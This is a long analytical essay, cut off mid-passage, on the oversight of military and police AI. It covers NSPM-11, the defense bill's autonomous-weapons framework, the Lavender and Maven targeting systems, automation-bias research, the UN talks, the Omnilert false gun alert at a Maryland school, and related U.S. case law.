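On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11) on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. It gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that, because AI is changing quickly.

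The memorandum also covers companies that restrict the government's use of their AI. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) links the memorandum to the dispute over Claude. The memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with such companies, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Small Wars Journal says this applies to a "repeated pattern of conduct" that is inconsistent with the memorandum's policy. Companies also may not disable models that the government has already deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026).

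The 90 days ended on September 3. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new directive, so the 2023 version was still the latest public text. Officials may have missed the deadline, or they may have finished a revision without releasing it. A law from December 2023 requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members of Congress may know more than the public does.

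Senator Ruben Gallego's June 12 letter to Hegseth was about the rewrite Trump had ordered, not a finished text. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

Supporters of the memorandum argue that the military needs to adopt AI faster. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) also promises "robust, steerable, controllable" systems and clear lines of accountability. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the order to update military AI policies. The case for more autonomy is strong where an enemy jams radio links, because a drone that needs an operator's approval is useless once it loses contact. Ukrainian intelligence says that a Russian drone called the V2U, first deployed in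 February 2025, can already choose and attack targets without an operator.

Jamming is a better argument for autonomous weapons that attack tanks or radars far from civilians than for those that attack people in a city. An operator may be the only one who can tell a fighter from a shop guard, and the operator can't do this for a drone that has lost contact.

EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Other critics say the Pentagon's 2023 directive was already too loose because it left its standard undefined and lets one official grant a waiver. They are right about the waiver. Under NSPM-11, an agency needs a waiver to keep a contract with an uncooperative AI company. That waiver lasts at most a year, and the agency must report it to two of the president's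 advisers. The 2023 directive sets neither condition on a waiver to field an autonomous weapon without senior review.

The complaint about the undefined standard is only partly fair, because a precise definition would have to cover both ship defense and street fighting and could easily be too strict for one or too weak for the other. The Pentagon could make more progress by stating how long a target group remains valid after it scatters, which software updates require a new review, and when a waiver expires. These changes would also help companies and commanders move quickly, since they would know in advance when they needed approval.

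### The 2027 defense bill

A statute could stop the Pentagon from weakening these rules on its own. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. According to Arms Control Today, the framework would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but add more specific requirements:

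- Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or stop it.
- The weapon must have a fail-safe way to return to manual control and must give its controllers enough data to monitor it.
- It must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The department must keep a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

The framework would also write the directive's review process into law and forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

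The records would be especially useful in a case like the scattered tanks, because investigators could see whether the swarm had tracked a vehicle from the original formation or found another tank of the same model. The supervision requirement would be harder to apply. If operators must be able to stop a weapon throughout its mission, the military could not use a weapon designed to keep attacking after jamming cut the link. If the stop function only has to work while the link is up, the requirement adds much less.

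The framework had support from both parties. It largely followed a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Senator Mark Kelly, another Democrat, added a provision on human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Senator Adam Schiff had proposed separate design and safety requirements in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

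Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argued in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the proposals in Congress still left important gaps in protecting civilians. Arms Control Today found the committee's text less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. The framework relied on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons worked against realistic enemies, but the administration's budget request would have cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

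The House passed its own defense bill in July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. It is unclear how much of the Senate framework survived. The first two titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on procurement and research, list no general framework for autonomous weapons, though they include narrower sections on autonomous defenses against small drones and on the autonomy of unmanned ships. The framework could still be in a later title, where Congress often puts general defense policy. Both chambers still had to pass the negotiated bill.

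### A command for autonomous warfare

The Senate Armed Services Committee said its draft would also have let the Pentagon create a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* that a four-star general would lead the command. Hegseth announced his own plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. It would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters and have some of the powers of a military service.

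The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by January 7, 2027, and wants the command to reach initial operating capability by October 1, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new unified combatant command needs authorization from Congress. The memo suggests that the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act in time.

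Directive 3000.09 would apply to the new command as it does to the rest of the department. The command would have reason to want weapons quickly, because it would help build them and have to show that they worked in war. Under the 2023 text, the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon all work outside the command. If the revised directive let the commander approve such weapons instead, the same organization could develop a weapon, judge whether it was safe and send it into use.

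## Software that proposes targets: Lavender and Maven

An army can use software to help choose targets without owning an autonomous weapon. Israel's Lavender and the American Maven Smart System mark people or places as possible targets, and a person then orders the strike, often by a piloted aircraft. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons probably does not cover such software, so the main safeguard is the person who checks the label before the attack.

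### From a video feed to an air strike

In an invented example, an army fighting in a city is looking for the place where its enemy assembles rockets.

1. A drone films a street for three days, and the army intercepts phone calls nearby.
2. Software combines the video, the calls and older reports. It labels one house "rocket workshop", with a score of 0.87, because trucks stop there at night and someone inside has called a known fighter.
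3. An analyst compares the label with the original evidence and either rejects it or proposes the house as a target.
4. A second officer approves the target. Specialists choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians it would kill, and a lawyer gives advice.
5. A commander decides whether to attack.
6. A pilot drops the bomb, or calls off the attack after seeing children outside.

The Israeli military describes a similar process (IDF, 2024), in which an analyst identifies the target, an intelligence officer approves it and an operational commander decides on the strike. Each person relies on what the previous one passed on. If the commander sees only "rocket workshop, confirmed by analyst", they cannot know that the analyst spent 20 seconds on it or that the trucks might have been delivering flour.

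### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reprints it. The officers said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants and then looked for them in everyone else. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and at one point it listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets, according to Fortune (2024). The training data included some civil defense workers, which could have taught the software to treat rescuers as fighters.

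The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the list about 90% accurate. The army then reportedly let analysts act on the list with little further checking. They spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure the person was a man.

If 10% of Lavender's 37,000 labels were wrong, it marked about 3,700 people who had only a loose connection to an armed group, or none. The 10% must be the share of listed people who did not belong on the list, because wrongly marking 10% of Gaza's roughly one million adults would have produced about 100,000 false labels, far more than the whole list. The figure of 3,700 is rough because it applies the error rate from one sample to everyone on the list. It also does not measure deaths, because nobody has published how many of the listed people Israel attacked.

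The reported check would have caught few of these errors. Hamas's military wing has no women, so an analyst who saw a woman's name knew the label was wrong. But a male police officer or a militant's male cousin would pass the check just as a fighter would.

Fortune reported that analysts hurried because the list was so long and most people on it were of low importance. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take 6,200 hours, or about eight weeks for a team of 20. An army with the resources to bomb thousands of buildings can assign 20 analysts to this work.

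The Israeli military rejects this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and does not list confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It also denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. Its rules require an analyst to examine each target independently, and nobody may rely solely on a person's presence in the database.

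The IDF's denial that it makes any prediction directly contradicts the officers' description of scores. The rest of its reply contradicts them less than it seems to, because it describes the army's rules, while the officers described what people did. An army can require an independent examination and still have analysts who finish one in 20 seconds. The IDF updated its longer explanation on October 19, 2026, but it gives no error rate, review time or number of rejected names, any of which would be better evidence than the rules.

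Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Fortune could not verify the officers' claims, and Human Rights Watch (2024) found it impossible to document when and where Israel was using the tools. The officers' account is detailed and plausible, but the figure of 3,700 depends entirely on it.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to recognize objects in drone video. The current system, built by the company Palantir, also takes in satellite images, radar data and intercepted signals. According to Air Force Times, it classifies targets, recommends weapons and prepares strike plans. Maven has used Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who starts from a finished justification may find it harder to notice what is missing.

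Maven is attractive because it saves labor. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) found that a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that took about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to make 1,000 decisions an hour to accept or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, a day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons. Vision of Humanity, citing the US military's Central Command, reported that US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day and over 13,000 by April 9.

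Maven's share of these targets is uncertain. The Decoder reported that Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Air Force Times said the system produced hundreds of coordinates. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found it unclear exactly how the military was using Maven.

The Pentagon has published no error rate for Maven in Iran. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, but those figures don't measure what share of Maven's labels were false. If, for example, 1% of 13,000 targets were wrong, US forces would have struck 130 places by mistake. At the 10% error rate reported for Lavender, the number would be 1,300.

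The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, was certainly a mistaken target. A missile hit it on the first day. Klare puts the death toll at over 170, mostly students, and cites a New York Times report that an ongoing US investigation had found the United States responsible. According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, US records classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, and although an analyst wrote a note in 2019 that the site had changed, the military's systems were not connected and nobody planning the strike saw it.

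If this account is right, newer systems passed on an old label that a person had given the school. A reviewer who checked the target against the same records would have found no discrepancy. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the school. It is still unclear whether another part of Maven put the building on the target list.

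The Pentagon has been slow to answer that question. Its investigation began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In mid-October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

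In February 2024, US aircraft struck sites in Iraq, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find the targets. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, although reports had put the number of civilians killed at up to three. When journalists asked whether AI had been involved in these strikes, Central Command said it "did not know", according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. If a military does not record which strikes began with a software label, it cannot work out how often the labels are wrong.

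### What the law requires before an attack

The law of armed conflict applies to the fighting in Gaza and Iran. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Iran signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. All three must still follow customary law, the rules that states generally accept as binding without a treaty. These include many of the Protocol's rules on attacks. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual sets out the American interpretation of the law.

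| Duty | Additional Protocol I | US Law of War Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives (Articles 48, 51 and 52) | Same basic rule |
| Doubt | Treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt; presume that a home or school is not in military use (Articles 50 and 52) | Since 2023, presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise |
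| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage (Articles 51 and 57) | Same basic rule |
| Precautions | Do "everything feasible" to verify the target, and limit harm to civilians (Article 57) | Take feasible precautions |
| Legal review | Review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" (Article 36) | Department policy requires reviews of weapons and weapon systems |

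The Manual states that these duties fall on people, not weapons. A label therefore cannot fulfil a duty by itself, but a person may be entitled to rely on a label to an extent that depends on the duty.

**Distinction.** In the rocket workshop example, the label is evidence that the house is a military objective. It could be good evidence if the analyst can see what it is based on and knows how often such labels have been right in similar neighborhoods. With only a score, the analyst can't tell whether the house contains rockets or flour. The problem is worse in a city, where fighters and civilians use the same roads, phone networks and apartment blocks.

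**Doubt.** Even if 87% of labels with a score of 0.87 are correct, 13% are wrong. The Protocol presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not give a percentage at which doubt begins. Britain, which ratified the Protocol, interprets this presumption as applying only if substantial doubt remains after the attacker has assessed the information. Until July 2023, the US Manual stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. The revised version is closer to the Protocol, but it still allows a commander to act in good faith on the available information even if some uncertainty remains.

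This difference could matter for a list like Lavender's. A commander following the US Manual might argue that the label is information indicating that a man is a fighter. Under the Protocol's wording, an officer who knows that one label in ten is wrong has a reason to doubt every name, and confirming that the person is male does not remove that doubt. The argument based on the US Manual is also weak if the officer could easily have found out more.

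**Proportionality.** Software can estimate how many people are in a targeted house from phone signals or video. It cannot determine whether six civilian deaths would be excessive, because the law gives no formula for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. The officers in the +972 investigation said the army had allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant on Lavender's list. The IDF denies using such categories and says it assesses every strike individually. If officers did apply a fixed number, it replaced the judgment that the law requires. A false label also invalidates the assessment, because killing a man who is not a fighter brings no military advantage to weigh against his neighbors' deaths.

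**Precautions.** Labels can help most with this duty. Attackers must verify the target, choose a method and time that limit civilian harm, warn civilians if circumstances permit, and stop if they learn the target is unlawful. Software could quickly find a recent photograph of the house or a nearby school. This also raises the standard, because a commander who can get a new satellite image in a minute can hardly argue that checking was not feasible.

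The reported use of Lavender looks poor by this test. The Conversation describes another Israeli system, Where's Daddy?, from the +972 report. It alerted the army when a listed man came home, often to his family. A man at home with his children is usually not about to attack anyone, so the army could normally have taken more than 20 seconds. Waiting until he left the house might also have spared his family.

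**Legal review.** Before using a new weapon, a state must determine whether the law would forbid some or all uses of it. The Protocol's phrase "means or method" is broad enough to include software that decides which people an army considers attacking. The American policy refers to weapons and weapon systems, so a lawyer could conclude that Maven needs no review, although reviewing it would be sensible.

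### Do people correct the machine?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people respond to machine advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from a human or an AI system, and could then change their answers. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to trust it too little.

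People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the machine's advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among people who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and what the researchers had told them about the adviser's competence. An army that gives its analysts a one-day course on AI might make automation bias worse. However, the participants were members of the public, and trained analysts may behave differently.

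Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran a harsher test in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a quick series of photographs marked as enemies or civilians, then one of the photographs again without its mark. They had to remember how it had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% after it, the level expected from guessing.

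It is worrying that people who were mostly right deferred to a machine whose advice carried no information. Real targeting software gives better advice, so following it would usually do less damage. But an analyst with 20 seconds and a grainy image would probably defer at least as readily.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, so adding a person to the process does not guarantee fewer mistakes. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination tended to do better when the person alone was more accurate than the AI.

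*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, suggests that pressure to approve many targets, fatigue, and automation bias may have contributed to hurried reviews. Training does little about quotas or tired staff. An army could measure the problem by slipping known false labels into analysts' work and counting how many they reject, much as airport security tests its screeners with images of fake weapons. If analysts approve nearly all of the false labels, their review is not a useful check.

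### Could the software protect civilians?

The strongest argument for these tools is that people also make terrible targeting mistakes. Analysts get tired, forget reports and miss a note in another database. The Minab strike is an argument against hasty targeting, but also for better software, because a system that connected the 2019 note to the target list might have saved the school. The IDF argues that its tools make analysis more precise and reduce errors. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has accepted that AI could help commanders make better decisions and lower the risk to civilians.

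But more accurate labels can lead to more attacks on the wrong targets if the number of targets grows. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's military, said in 2023 that an AI system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, whereas analysts had at times produced 50 a year. If the analysts were wrong about 10% of their targets, they would make five errors a year. A system that was wrong only 1% of the time would make five errors in five days.

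The comparison depends on what the army would have done without the software. Precise attacks on 100 buildings could save many lives if the army would otherwise have shelled whole neighborhoods. But if it would have run out of targets and stopped, the software made the extra attacks possible. The available evidence from Gaza fits the second possibility better, since the officers described using Lavender to target junior militants whom the army would not previously have spent time tracking down.

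Human Rights Watch raises a different objection, that the Israeli tools apparently depend on constant surveillance of everyone in Gaza. Even a perfectly accurate list would require the army to collect data on more than two million people so it could score them.

### The UN talks and the missing trigger

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members add rules on particular weapons by consensus. On September 4, 2026, an expert group under the treaty adopted a report on its work since 2024, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

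The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that most members supported a proposal to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". At about 3:30 on Saturday morning, the word was changed to "elaborate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed.

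The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write an "instrument" that may or may not be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary rules and that Russia considers existing law sufficient. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. The ICRC's disappointment seems justified, since either the United States or Russia can still block a binding text in 2028.

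Even a binding text might not cover Lavender or Maven. The expert group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Delegates argued over whether to include "identify". An earlier version had only "select and engage", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The argument makes little difference for targeting software, because both versions require the system to engage the target, and Lavender and Maven leave that to people.

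Connecting such software to a weapon could change whether it fits the group's description of an autonomous weapon. Before the group adopted its report, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. If Maven could send a target straight to an armed drone that could attack without an operator, the combination would probably count as an autonomous weapon. If the drone needed an operator's approval to fire, the combination would probably fall outside the description, and it would count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive.

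## A false gun alert at a Maryland school

On October 20, 2025, software connected to the security cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, marked a student's bag of Doritos as a gun. Two school safety officials and a police representative looked at the picture and cancelled the alert within about two minutes. Armed police still came and handcuffed the student, 16-year-old Taki Allen. No drone was involved, but a drone carrying similar software could produce the same alert, and the same legal rules would apply to the responding officers.

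### From 7:04 to 7:23

The school district introduced the software, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, in 2023 and had it running in all 165 of its schools by spring 2024. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that Omnilert's own staff first review any alert above a set threshold and then pass it to the district. The district's safety department validates or cancels it, and should call the police only after validating it. Principals also receive alerts and cancellations, but only for awareness, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), which gives most of this timeline:

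| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert. The students' later lawsuit says the software gave a 90% probability of a gun. |
| 7:05–7:06 | The district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a police department liaison for schools review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 | Principal Kate Smith reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours. |
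| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

Maryland's inspector general for education later investigated how the principal had missed the cancellation. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The Baltimore Banner reported that looking closely at an image on a phone could cause someone to overlook the text cancelling the alert. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

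Fifteen people received the original alert, and ten of them worked for the police department. One police representative had helped cancel it in Omnilert's system, but that did not prevent someone from reporting it by phone, and eleven minutes later the precinct treated the principal's report as new.

The report also lost information as people passed it on. The safety officials had a picture and a short video to compare with the label. The first officer had a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. It left out that the source was a camera and that three people had rejected the alert.

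Allen recalled about eight police cars. Officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, and found no weapon. They looked at the picture only afterward, and several thought it looked more like a bag, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. They might have kept their guns holstered if someone had sent them the picture on the way.

### "Working as intended"

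The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting, the coloring of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said that most people would still see a gun in the image. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that "it looked like a bag of chips."

The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also defended the program, saying that it had signalled an alert for humans to check. That is accurate for the first two minutes, but a district also relies on phones, staff and police procedures to turn an alert into a response, and those failed. The district's spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol by calling the resource officer, then clarified that administrators should deal with the central security office.

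In a November 2025 report, the inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, send alerts through Omnilert's app instead of by text message, and train staff and police twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that principals had received the in-person training the district described, because nobody produced attendance records. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators that month. On November 7, police responded to another Omnilert alert at Parkville High School, in the same district, and found no weapon, according to Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security* (2025).

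The inspector general found no racial bias in the alert about Allen, who is Black, because the software analyzes objects and not a person's race or gender. This reasoning is incomplete, because a program that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about people with darker skin, for example if it is worse at distinguishing their hands from a dark object in poor light. Only a comparison of error rates by skin tone would show whether this software makes more such mistakes. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which testing the software could not determine.

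Charles County, also in Maryland, sends its Omnilert alerts only to a central security team. The district's safety director, Jason Stoddard, said that "principals are not security experts" and that the district had had no false positives. He also described contacting the parents of students who had been playing with toy weapons, so he may not count an alert about a toy as a false positive. Sending alerts only to a central team would have prevented what happened at Kenwood, because the principal would have had no alert to forward.

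On November 17, 2026, Allen and three friends who had been with him sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials in state court. According to *Omnilert Litigation*, a summary by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, police handcuffed and searched all four. The students claim that the stop and searches were illegal, that the district lacked adequate procedures, and that Omnilert was negligent. They want damages and an order suspending the system until the county has better ways to verify alerts, communicate cancellations and train staff.

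Police said at the time that the officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided". After the suit, Omnilert said it was "truly sorry for the fear" the families had felt, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026).

A student injured in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is also suing Omnilert, alleging that its system failed to detect the gunman's pistol. Raising the threshold for alerts to avoid false alarms like the one at Kenwood would increase the risk of missing real guns.

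### Why most gun alerts are wrong

The Kenwood lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. The inspector general found only that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. Some of the others showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so those alerts were not necessarily mistakes.

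The inspector general also found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, before any alert reached the district. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce about 400 alerts, fewer than four of which would need the police.

Rates like these are normal when software looks for something rare, even if the software is very good. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, 10 of whom carry guns, and the software catches 99% of the guns and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would raise about 10 correct alerts and 1,000 wrong ones, so only about 1% of alerts would be right. That is lower than the 8% in the earlier drone example because guns are ten times rarer here.

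A vendor could truthfully advertise the same software as 99% accurate. In a laboratory test with 100 guns and 100 phones, it would raise 99 correct alerts and one false alert. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court preferred controlled tests to field records as evidence that a drug-sniffing dog is reliable. That approach could mislead a judge about a gun detector, because guns are much rarer among the people the cameras normally film than in a test with equal numbers of guns and phones.

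A second check can help a great deal if the reviewer rarely accepts a false alert. Suppose that each reviewer recognizes 90% of the real guns that reach them:

| Who checks the alert | Correct alerts left | False alerts left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| A hurried reviewer who accepts half the false alerts | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| A careful reviewer who accepts 5% of them | 9 | 50 | 15% |
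| Two careful reviewers, one after the other | 8 | 2 or 3 | About 76% |

The last row assumes that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If both look at the same blurry frame, a bag that fooled the first may well fool the second. Looking at the video, calling someone at the scene or using another camera would make the second check more independent. Each extra check also takes time and, in this example, misses a gun.

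Like probable cause, reasonable suspicion has no fixed percentage. But a judge who knew that 99 of every 100 alerts were wrong should not accept an alert alone as grounds for stopping someone. An alert still raises the chance that a particular person has a gun from one in 10,000 to about one in 100, which is a good reason to look at the picture.

### A misread license plate

The Ninth Circuit's *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014) dealt with officers who skipped the second check. On the night of March 30, 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco police car misread one character of Denise Green's license plate and matched it to a stolen vehicle. The photograph was too blurry to read, and the officers in the car already had a suspect in custody, so they radioed the match to other officers. A dispatcher confirmed that the plate was wanted but said it belonged to a gray GMC truck,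 and Green was driving a burgundy Lexus.

Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard this and followed Green. He waited behind her at a red light with a clear view of her plate but never read all of it. When backup arrived, at least four officers drew their guns, and Green was handcuffed while on her knees. Kim ran her full plate only after officers had searched her and the car. By her account, the stop lasted up to 20 minutes.

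The trial judge ruled for the police, reasoning that Kim could assume the officers in the first car had checked the plate. The appeals court reversed because those officers had never said they had. A jury could find that Kim lacked reasonable suspicion, that he had in effect arrested Green without probable cause, and that the officers used excessive force.

The judges also wrote that an unconfirmed plate reader match does not by itself justify a stop. San Francisco did not dispute this, and it trained its officers to confirm the plate by eye and check that it was still wanted. The ruling therefore gives less guidance about a department that trains officers to act on the alert alone.

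The Ninth Circuit extended this reasoning in *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024). A motor vehicle agency had issued the wrong plates for Hasmik Chinaryan's car, which looked like a stolen one. About a dozen officers and a helicopter crew helped stop her, and officers pointed guns at her, her teenage daughter and a friend. The court denied the officers qualified immunity at that stage because *Green* and an earlier case had established that suspicion of car theft alone does not justify such a stop. But it upheld the jury's verdict that the city was not liable for failing to train them.

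These rulings don't bind courts in Maryland, and their facts also limit how much they help the Kenwood students. In both cases, police had no information that the driver was armed. At Kenwood, they had a report of a weapon from a school, where carrying a gun is generally illegal, which makes drawing their guns easier to justify under the test for police force. The *Green* court also said that Kim could have relied on a colleague who had wrongly confirmed the plate. The Kenwood officers can similarly say that they relied on a colleague's report.

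The students' best answer comes from *United States v. Hensley* (1985), a case about a police bulletin for a robbery suspect. The Supreme Court held that officers may stop someone because of another department's bulletin if the people who issued it had reasonable suspicion. If they did not, the stop is illegal, although the officers who relied on the bulletin may have a defense against damages. The resource officer at Kenwood relied on a principal's message and an image from a cancelled alert. A court may find that enough, since the officer apparently didn't know about the cancellation. But the court could instead consider what the police department as a whole knew, and the department's representative had already helped reject the alert.

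The three friends have a better case than Allen, because the software flagged only him. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that police could not search a bar's customers just because they had a warrant to search the bar and the bartender. Officers facing a possible gun can take some control of the people around it, but standing near a friend is not enough to justify handcuffing and searching someone.

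### A warrant that no longer existed

The Kenwood search found nothing, so there was no evidence to exclude. *Herring v. United States* (2009) is the main precedent for cases in which police act on a mistaken record and do find evidence. In Alabama in 2004, an investigator asked whether Bennie Dean Herring had any outstanding warrants. A clerk in a neighboring county found one in a database, and officers arrested Herring and discovered methamphetamine and a pistol. A court had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier, but nobody had updated the database. The clerk noticed the error within about 15 minutes and called back, but officers had already made the arrest.

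The Supreme Court voted five to four to let prosecutors use the evidence. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that excluding it would deter little, because the mistake was isolated negligence by someone who did not take part in the arrest. He indicated that the result could differ if police had been reckless in keeping their records or if errors were systemic. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that police rely so heavily on databases that they need a strong incentive to keep them accurate.

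A prosecutor would probably cite *Herring* to defend a search based on a false gun alert. The case is a poor comparison if the department knows that nearly all its alerts are wrong, because errors that occur at a predictable rate are not isolated. A department could avoid that knowledge by keeping no records of false alerts, so courts should also ask whether it tried to find out how often its alerts are wrong.

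### What Detroit agreed to

Detroit's 2024 settlement over face recognition shows what a rule requiring an independent check could look like. Police were investigating a 2018 theft of watches from a Shinola store when face recognition software matched a blurry image of the thief to an old driver's license photo of Robert Williams, who had not been at the store. Police put his picture in a photo lineup for a security contractor who had seen only the store's video, and she picked him out. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams at home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

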